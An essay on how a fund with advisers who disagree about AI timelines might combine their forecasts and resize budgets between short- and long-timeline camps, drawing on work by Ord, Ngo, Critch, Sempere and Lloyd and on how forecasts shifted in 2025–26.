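Ord's essay for Forethought supports this kind of averaging. He argues that when well-informed people still disagree after long debate, everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. To keep a narrow forecast, someone has to believe that equally capable opponents are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, when the chance of that is about half. The forecasters also draw on evidence and rules of thumb from different fields, which no one person is well placed to judge.

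Ord thinks people could do a lot worse than mix the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. A mixture is a linear average of whole distributions, and Ord's conclusion depends partly on averaging them this way. When forecasts cover several periods, the geometric rule multiplies the advisers' probabilities for each period, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The forecasts in this table are invented.

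| | Before 2030 | 2030s | 2040 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Adviser B | 1% | 29% | 70% |
| Linear average | 35.5% | 29% | 35.5% |
| Geometric pool | 18.3% | 63.4% | 18.3% |

The linear average keeps both early and late arrival as serious possibilities. The geometric pool puts most probability on the 2030s because that is the only period to which both advisers gave more than a very small probability, though neither considered it the most likely. Favouring the 2030s would be reasonable if each adviser had good evidence against the other's favourite dates. If one of them is wrong, the fund would be preparing mostly for the 2030s when it should be preparing for both early and late arrival. Kokotajlo and Erdil seem to disagree more about how to read the evidence than about facts that only one of them knows, which favours the linear average.

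### Combining plans instead of probabilities

In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2022) argues that averaging beliefs is often the wrong approach. When people lack the time, information or ability to merge two worldviews, he thinks they should make a plan based on each one and then combine the plans, for instance by giving each a share of the budget.

One of Ngo's arguments is that averaging loses the connections between beliefs. Suppose one worldview expects you to get into MIT but regret going, and another expects MIT to reject you but thinks you would have loved it. If you average your chance of admission and how much you would like MIT separately, you get a fair chance of something fairly good, even though neither worldview thinks you should put much effort into applying.

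A fund could make the same mistake with AI work. Suppose one adviser gives the short world a 90% chance but thinks AI work would achieve only 1 unit per dollar there, because it would come too late to help much. Another gives the short world a 5% chance but expects 20 units per dollar. Multiplying each adviser's probability by their yield gives expected values of 0.9 and 1 unit per dollar from that world. If the fund instead averages the probabilities to 47.5% and the yields to 10.5, then multiplies, it gets about 5 units per dollar, roughly five times either adviser's estimate.

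The fund can avoid this by averaging the final expected values, which gives 0.95. Ngo accepts that, but doubts that averaging expected values is workable either. If one worldview favours changing culture and another favours technical research, their results may be very hard to measure in a common unit. Even with a common unit, a worldview that takes tiny chances of enormous payoffs at face value could determine every decision.

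Ngo also distinguishes making good predictions from giving good advice. Someone who never believes extreme claims will usually be right, but may miss the few extreme opportunities that matter most. An overconfident forecaster may still rank the options correctly. If everyone defers to the average opinion, people stop developing their own views, which makes groupthink more likely.

Ngo admits several difficulties. Plans can be harder to combine than probabilities, as when turning left is best under one worldview and turning right is best under the other, though a budget is easier to divide. Advice is harder to check than predictions, because people follow only a little of the advice they get. Some worldviews deserve more influence over some people or situations than others, and Ngo has no complete account of how to set that influence. Representatives need to understand one another to bargain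 well, but if they understood one another well enough, they might not need to bargain. They might also make threats. Ngo replies that the proposal is for people who can't merge their beliefs, and that such people find rough compromises fairly intuitive.

A reader objected that this treats each worldview as a single unit and ignores its contents. In the reader's experience, most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, so two of them seldom conflict directly. When they do, the reader argued, people should find out which claim doesn't apply to the case in question. Until then, they should admit that one of them is wrong and that nobody knows which. Ngo answered that broad worldviews clash even on subjects they say little about, and that people sometimes have to act before they have resolved the clash. By the end of the exchange, the two suspected that they mostly agreed.

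For arrival dates, examining the reasoning behind a disagreement can be quite simple. Suppose the advisers who said 60% and 1% both think companies have an 80% chance of automating AI research within three years. One sees a 75% chance that automation would then lead to transformative AI, and the other sees a 1.25% chance. The fund now knows that it should look for evidence about the second step, because faster automation wouldn't do much to settle the argument. It would not have learned this by splitting its budget into two $50 million shares.

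Ngo's argument is therefore stronger against averaging people's views of what grants achieve than against averaging their forecast dates, which at least share a scale. If a fund's advisers also disagree about how AI work helps, and the fund can't turn their answers into comparable estimates of what grants would achieve, it has a reason to fund some of each plan.

### A loan that depends on AI

Timeline camps with separate budgets could bet against each other, since each thinks the other has the odds wrong. An ordinary bet wouldn't suit the camp that expects AI sooner, because it would collect its winnings only after transformative AI had arrived, when money might no longer help. The other camp would need to pay it first, and it could pay later if its forecast turned out to be wrong.

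Suppose the long camp gives the short camp $20 million now, and the short camp promises to pay back $60 million from future budgets if transformative AI has not arrived by an agreed date. The long camp thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be repaid, so it expects to get back $54 million. The short camp thinks there is a 10% chance that it will have to pay, so it expects to pay $6 million. Both camps expect to profit, as they would with any promised repayment between about $22 million and $200 million.

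Camps can also make ordinary loans, which the borrower repays whatever happens. These make sense if AI grants are urgent and the lender's projects will be nearly as useful in ten years. A camp could also buy insurance, paying a small sum now to receive more if the outcome it fears most starts to look likely. Two camps that agree on the odds can still bet if each wants more money in the scenario where its own projects do the most good.

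The lender's main worry is default. The short camp owes money only if AI is late, and its donors may be poorest then, especially if they hold AI shares. Even if it can repay, it may honestly believe the $60 million would do more good in a new emergency, such as a pandemic. If the long camp is 90% sure AI will miss the deadline, it needs at least a 37% chance of repayment after a missed deadline to break even.

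Independent donors could write a contract or rely on their reputations, particularly if they belong to the same movement and expect to need one another again. A single foundation can enforce the deal more easily by writing the repayment into its later budgets. Either way, the parties have to agree which milestone counts as arrival, since $60 million could depend on whether AI has reached it. The lender also risks the borrower spending the loan so successfully that the foundation gives the borrower a larger share of later budgets.

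### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Both camps want the loan, but that doesn't necessarily make it a good idea. Under what economists call the Pareto principle, society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the principle treats agreement for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity, like agreement for the same reasons.

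A duel is an extreme case. Both men want to fight because each is confident that he will win, but at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, suppose two camps consider a wager in which the winner gains 1 unit of good and the loser loses 5. If each camp is 85% sure of winning, each expects to gain 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 units, so both accept, even though together they are certain to lose 4 units.

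Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, respond by limiting the Pareto principle to choices that involve only beliefs everyone shares. With this limit and their other assumptions, society's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values, and its probabilities a weighted average of theirs. Rejecting spurious agreement therefore leads back to linear averaging. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) extends this kind of result to people who hold ranges of probabilities. For example, if one adviser says 40–70% and another says 1–10%, averaging with equal weights gives 20.5–40%. That whole range is above the 18% threshold, although the advisers' own ranges are on opposite sides of it.

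*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) criticizes the limited principle on the grounds that people can agree on a probability and still be making a mistake they would correct if they shared what they knew. In the card game, Ann and Ben both give Cat a 50% chance of winning, and both prefer a certain $60 to a bet that pays $100 if Cat wins. Under the limited principle, the group should take the $60. If Ann and Ben compared cards, they would take the bet instead.

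Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that is easier to apply to a deal. They think people may freely trade on differences in taste, since tastes can't be wrong, but a trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean somebody is mistaken. A deal passes if everyone wants it and would still want it under at least one shared set of probabilities.

If the camps care only about money, the loan fails. The long camp profits if the chance of repayment is above one third, and the short camp profits if it is below one third, so no single probability makes both want the deal. But if the short camp belongs to a donor who funds only AI work, and a dollar spent on it does twice as much good now as after the deadline, that donor gains as long as the chance of repayment is below two thirds. Both sides then gain at any probability between one third and two thirds,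 and the loan passes. It now moves money to the time when each side can use it best, which would be worthwhile even if they agreed about when AI will arrive.

### Several donors or one fund

The same loan looks different if both camps want to do as much good as possible, measured in the units of the running example. It moves $20 million from other work to AI work, which gains 180 million units in the short world and loses 40 million in the long world. The value of the repayment depends on what the short camp would otherwise have done with the $60 million after the deadline.

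| What the short camp would otherwise fund after the deadline | Gain in the short world | Gain in the long world | Expected gain by the long camp's forecast | Expected gain by the short camp's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI work | 180m units | 80m | 90m | 170m |
| Other work | 180m units | −40m | −18m | 158m |

If the short camp would have kept funding AI work, the repayment redirects $60 million to projects that do twice as much good, and the loan helps in both worlds. But if the short camp accepts that it was wrong, it will fund other work anyway. Both camps would then spend the money in the same way, so the repayment achieves nothing and the long camp should refuse the loan. Between camps with the same values, this deal therefore works only if one of them wouldn't respond properly to the evidence.

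Separate donors may still have to bargain. Suppose two donors have $50 million each and share the same values, but one gives the short world a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%. If they pool their money and average their forecasts, they will put all $100 million into AI work. The donor who expects late AI would forecast 280 million units from this plan, compared with 325 million if each donor spends alone. That donor can reasonably refuse, and nobody has the authority to impose the average. The donors could use Nash's bargaining formula to settle on terms that both prefer to acting alone.

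A single fund has no such partner to satisfy. If it trusts both forecasts equally, its own credence is 50%, and a loan between two of its budgets is a bet with itself. If the short camp would otherwise keep funding AI work, the loan gains the fund an expected 130 million units compared with keeping two fixed budgets. The fund would gain 235 million, without any loan agreement, by putting its whole present budget into AI work and moving the later $60 million to other work if the deadline passed.

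## How should budget shares change as evidence about timelines arrives?

Besides passed deadlines, funders can learn about AI timelines from test results, company reports and revised forecasts. These appeared nearly every month in 2026, and any of them could have made the short world look more or less likely. An averaging fund can recalculate its budget with the new probability, but a fund with separate buckets also needs a rule for resizing them.

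### Updating two equal camps

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability. It multiplies the old odds by how much more likely the evidence was in one world than in the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence in the short world / chance of it in the long world)

Suppose one camp plans for short timelines and another for long ones, and each starts with $50 million, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 1. If a new result is twice as likely under short timelines as under long ones, the odds become 2 to 1, so the short camp should get 67% of the budget and the long camp 33%. After three independent results of that strength, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, and the shares are 89% and 11%.

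An averaging fund's spending changes less. With the diminishing returns used earlier, the share it spends on AI work starts at 71%, rises to 79% after one result and reaches 87% after three.

Evidence about AI is often less independent than it looks. For example, the AI Futures Project and Dwarkesh Patel both cited METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace to explain why their forecasts had changed. A fund that counted METR's report, the project's new forecasts and Patel's essay as three separate results would move to 89/11, when the evidence they share might justify only 67/33.

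A year in which AI doesn't arrive is evidence too. Suppose that in the short world AI is certain to arrive within five years, with each year equally likely, and that in the long world it won't arrive in any of them. A first year without AI then has a probability of 80% in the short world and 100% in the long one, so a 50/50 split between them moves to 44/56. After four such years the split is 17/83, even if the fund has learned nothing else.

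### Giving more influence to the better forecaster

Bayes' rule describes how one person should update their beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked how a machine should act for two owners with different beliefs and goals. The machine could also be a company, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, think the answer matters for treaties and joint ventures. A fund with several donors is a similar case.

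In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan.

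Critch proved that any efficient plan must work in this way. A plan is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other plan is better for one owner without being worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs. At every step, such a plan chooses the action that maximises

w1 × P1(evidence) × E1(U1) + w2 × P2(evidence) × E2(U2)

Here w1 and w2 are the owners' starting weights, P1 and P2 are the probabilities they had assigned to what the robot has since observed, and E1(U1) and E2(U2) are the utilities each expects, given their own beliefs. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, while cutting it in half scores 10. A robot whose weights never changed would do worse in expectation for at least one of them. But if the owners have the same beliefs, their relative weights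 stay the same whatever the robot observes.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The owners choose the plan before the evidence arrives, and the machine sticks to it.
- Each knows what the other believes, and they still disagree after taking that into account.
- The machine can choose between plans at random at the start.

Timeline camps may not meet the second condition, since people inside AI companies have seen things that outsiders haven't. Critch notes that Alice might then give up some control in exchange for what Bob knows. The result also doesn't specify the starting weights, and even a plan that serves only Alice counts as efficient, so it doesn't ensure that both owners would do better than they could separately. The owners may also have reasons to misreport their beliefs.

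The agreement over the cake also fails the no-betting test from the last section. Alice gains only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one third, so they would never both want the deal if they agreed on the probability. That may be acceptable between two donors with their own money. A single fund that cared equally about Alice and Bob would cut the cake in half, because the halves are worth 40 to them in total and the deal is worth only 30.

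If both camps have the same values, U1 and U2 are identical, and Critch's formula becomes an ordinary expected-value calculation using the linear average of the camps' forecasts. Bayes' rule gives more weight in that average to whichever camp predicted the evidence better. The theorem therefore gives such camps no reason to keep separate budgets, though it does support recording what each camp predicted.

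The result is stranger when the camps differ in values as well as facts. Suppose the short camp cares most about future generations and the long camp about people alive today. If AI progress is faster than the long camp expected, an efficient plan gives more weight to future generations, although nobody has learned anything about ethics. Critch admits that this is counterintuitive and explains it as the settling of a bet. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent on this principle and observed it settling such bets. Donors who never wanted the weight given to their values to depend on a forecast could reasonably reject the plan.

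### The cost of fixed yearly amounts

A fund could avoid these complications by giving each cause the same amount every year. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) argues that this wastes money even if nobody can say how much one cause matters relative to another.

Suppose AI work and pandemic work have fixed budgets, and the last million dollars in each buys the following amounts. The numbers are invented, and the two units need not be comparable.

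| What the last $1m buys | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI work | 6 units of AI safety | 2 units of AI safety |
| Pandemic work | 2 units of pandemic safety | 6 units of pandemic safety |

If the fund leaves its budgets alone in both years, it acts as though 2 units of pandemic safety were worth at least 6 units of AI safety in the first year, and 6 units of pandemic safety were worth at most 2 units of AI safety in the second. These exchange rates contradict each other. If the fund instead moved $1 million from pandemic work to AI work in the first year and moved it back in the second, it would gain 4 units of each kind of safety.

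One solution is to let the buckets trade. Sempere thinks this would work but calls it a hack, because the exchange rates would depend on things like how stubbornly each side negotiated. Sempere would prefer the fund to estimate the relative value of its causes and spend so that the last dollar is equally valuable in every cause and year, as an averaging fund does. But Sempere concedes that nobody can yet make those estimates well, especially for speculative work on the long-term future, and recommends funding research on them.

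The buckets can also fix the problem in the table without trading. If the AI bucket borrows $1 million from its own second-year budget and the pandemic bucket saves $1 million for the second year, each gains the same 4 units. A fund with only one cause has the same problem if it spends a fixed amount every year, and can fix it the same way. Open Philanthropy planned in 2018 to let each bucket either make a grant or save the money for later, so it was not proposing the simplest version that Sempere criticises. But each bucket would have had its own standard for that decision, so the fund could still have missed good trades between buckets.

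Both solutions require the fund to have some idea of next year's opportunities. In the table, the fund knew in advance that pandemic work would do better in the second year. When new evidence about AI makes one kind of work unexpectedly valuable, the fund can spend that bucket's savings or borrow against its later years, but it cannot go back and save more.

### What happens to a camp's savings?

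Letting the camps save and borrow creates a problem if their shares can change. Suppose each camp receives $50 million in 2026. The short camp spends all of its money at once, and the long camp saves all of its own. New evidence then lowers the fund's credence in the long world from 50% to 20%. If the long camp keeps its savings and receives 20% of another $100 million in 2027, it controls $70 million of the $150 million available, or 47%, even though the fund now considers its view unlikely.

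Lloyd discusses a similar problem for moral theories. In his property rights approach, theories can make contracts about future spending. He thinks a theory should lose much of its claim under such a contract if the person no longer finds it credible, because otherwise "the dead hand" of their past credences would govern them. He proposes asking what the theories would be doing today if the person had always had their present credences and evidence.

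Lloyd doesn't apply this rule to savings, but it suggests that the long camp should give $30 million of its savings to the short camp. With a 20% share in both years, the long camp would have received $20 million in 2026 and $20 million in 2027, so it should control $40 million in total.

The rule doesn't recover money that a camp has already spent. If the fund's credence in the short world had fallen to 20% instead, the short camp would still receive $20 million in 2027, even though it had spent $30 million more in 2026 than its revised share. A camp that expected to lose credence would therefore have a reason to spend quickly. That could be a serious problem for a long-timeline camp, whose best projects may be years away.

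Lloyd's rule also revises agreements when the facts become clearer. In one of his examples, a person has a 20% chance of receiving another 100 units of money later, and one theory gets less spending now in exchange for more influence over that money. A deal made at those odds would put about 75 of the 100 units toward the purchase that theory favours, compared with about 55 under a deal made with certainty that the money was coming. Lloyd thinks that if the money arrives, the person should spend about 55 units on that purchase. This is almost the reverse of Open Philanthropy's fairness agreements, which honour deals the parties would have made when they knew less. Lloyd's rule would also undermine insurance or loans between timeline camps, because those deals make sense only if the camps keep to them after learning the date.

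A fund whose staff share the same values can avoid the problem by keeping one reserve. When its forecast changes, it can reassign the reserve without working out which camp saved the money.

### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts changed a great deal over these two years, in both directions. *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. By the start of 2026, his median for the automation of coding was late 2029. A scenario's date isn't necessarily its authors' median, but his forecast had apparently moved later. It then moved earlier in April, August and November.

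Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR measures AI systems by the longest coding tasks they can complete, with length defined as the time a task takes a human. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from every 5.5 months to every 4. He also cut the length he thought full automation would require from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner.

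The August forecasts were about six months earlier for both Kokotajlo and Lifland. By then Lifland and colleagues had added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. The results were close to those of the old method, which made the group somewhat more confident.

The largest surprise came in November. METR thought AI had caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

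Patel's views moved further. The show notes for a 2025 Limitless Podcast interview give a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in 2026 superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months.

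Patel's main reason was progress in mathematics. AI was unreliable at addition in 2023, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours in 2026. These systems are best at well-defined problems, and Patel argued that this matters even more in AI research, where companies want working methods more than new theories. Patel also cited Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

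Erdil seems to have moved in the same direction. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared in a podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. That title implies a date around 2055, well after the 2040 median that Patel now reports.

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 (January 2026) | November 2027 (August 2026) |
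| Lifland | Full automation of coding | Early 2032 (January 2026) | January 2030 (August 2026) |
| Patel | General intelligence, then superintelligence | 60% chance by 2040 (2025) | By 2030 (November 2026) |
| Erdil | General intelligence, then full automation | About 30 years away (2025) | 2040 (November 2026) |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 (March 2026) | 2038 (July 2026) |

None of the five moved to a later date during 2026. The closest thing to evidence for later dates came in February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the speed in their scenario. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. Even at 65% of the scenario's speed, full automation of coding would arrive in 2028, which was earlier than Kokotajlo's median at the time, and the group listed the result among its reasons for moving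 its dates earlier. A fund should change its credence in each forecast according to how well that forecast predicted the evidence, even when a result sounds like a reason to expect AI later.

### Why a fund might move slowly

Suppose a fund had followed Kokotajlo closely, giving the short world a credence of 60% in early 2025, 35% at the start of 2026 and 65% in November. (These figures are invented to match the direction of his changes.) With diminishing returns, its budget for other work would have gone from $24 million to $38 million and then to $22 million. A pandemic team's budget would have grown by more than half, then fallen by over 40% within a year. If the fund had used timeline buckets in proportion to credence, the long camp's share would have changed even more, from 40% to 65% and then to 35%.

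Open Philanthropy had reasons to avoid this besides helping its specialists to plan. It thought philanthropy works best over long periods, because staff need years to build up knowledge and relationships. It wanted to stay in a cause long enough to judge the work fairly and to honour commitments that grantees could reasonably think it had made. Switching to a cause that looked only slightly better could easily lose more than it gained. It therefore expected to make a rough guess about the best causes, plan staff and budgets around that guess, and reconsider only occasionally.

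These reasons for moving money slowly still allow the fund to change its beliefs quickly. If the fund can already predict which way its next revision will go, it should make that revision now. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates forward three times in 2026, which might mean that each piece of news surprised them, or that they had reacted too little to the previous one. Todd's check of earlier predictions somewhat supports the second explanation. A fund that waits for cautious forecasters to change their minds and then spreads its own response over several years could be very late.

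But even the November evidence was uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The AI Futures group's methods gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, but the group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. It also had not settled why its August model had been wrong. A fund could take the estimate seriously and still wait for a second one before closing a programme that had taken years to build.

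### A rule with triggers, a review date and a limit

A fund could review its shares every January and decide a year ahead which evidence it will look for. For example, it might ask whether an independent evaluator will find that a second leading AI company has doubled its rate of progress. Suppose the fund thinks this finding has a 60% chance in the short world and a 20% chance in the long one. If the evaluator reports it, the odds of the short world triple, and a 50% credence in that world rises to 75%. If not, the odds halve, because the chance of no such finding was 40% in the short world and 80% in the long one, and the credence falls from 50% to 33%.

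The fund should write down both changes in advance, so that neither camp can later explain away a result it dislikes. It gives the event a 40% probability, and 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33% is about 50%, its present credence. If this weighted average didn't match its present credence, the fund's figures would contain a mistake. People with no budget at stake should set the probabilities, because camps that compete for money have a reason to skew their predictions.

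The fund then works out the best split for its new credence and moves toward it, within a limit on how much any share can change in a year. With diminishing returns, the best share for AI work rises from 71% to 82% if the event happens and falls to 61% if it doesn't. If the limit is 10 percentage points, the fund can make the whole cut at once but has to leave the last point or so of the increase until the following January.

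The limit matters more after stronger evidence. After the three results that moved the camps to 89/11, for example, the best share for AI work is 87%. If the fund stays at 71%, it does only as much good as a well-divided budget 7.5% smaller. Moving 10 points in the first year, to 81%, reduces that loss to below 2%, which gives most of the benefit of moving all the way to 87%. The smaller move also does much less damage if the evidence turns out to be wrong, because it cuts other work from $29 million to $19 million instead of to $13 million.

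A small unallocated reserve would let the fund respond faster without cutting anyone's grant. The fund also needs an exception for cases where it thinks AI might be only months away, since a change that takes three years would then come too late. It could require strong evidence from at least two independent sources before lifting the limit.

No list of triggers will include everything that matters. In January 2026, few funds would have thought to list METR's November estimate as a trigger, and under a strict annual review they would have had to wait two months to act on it. After a surprise of that size, funds should hold the review early but keep the usual limit on how much money can move until someone has checked the estimate.
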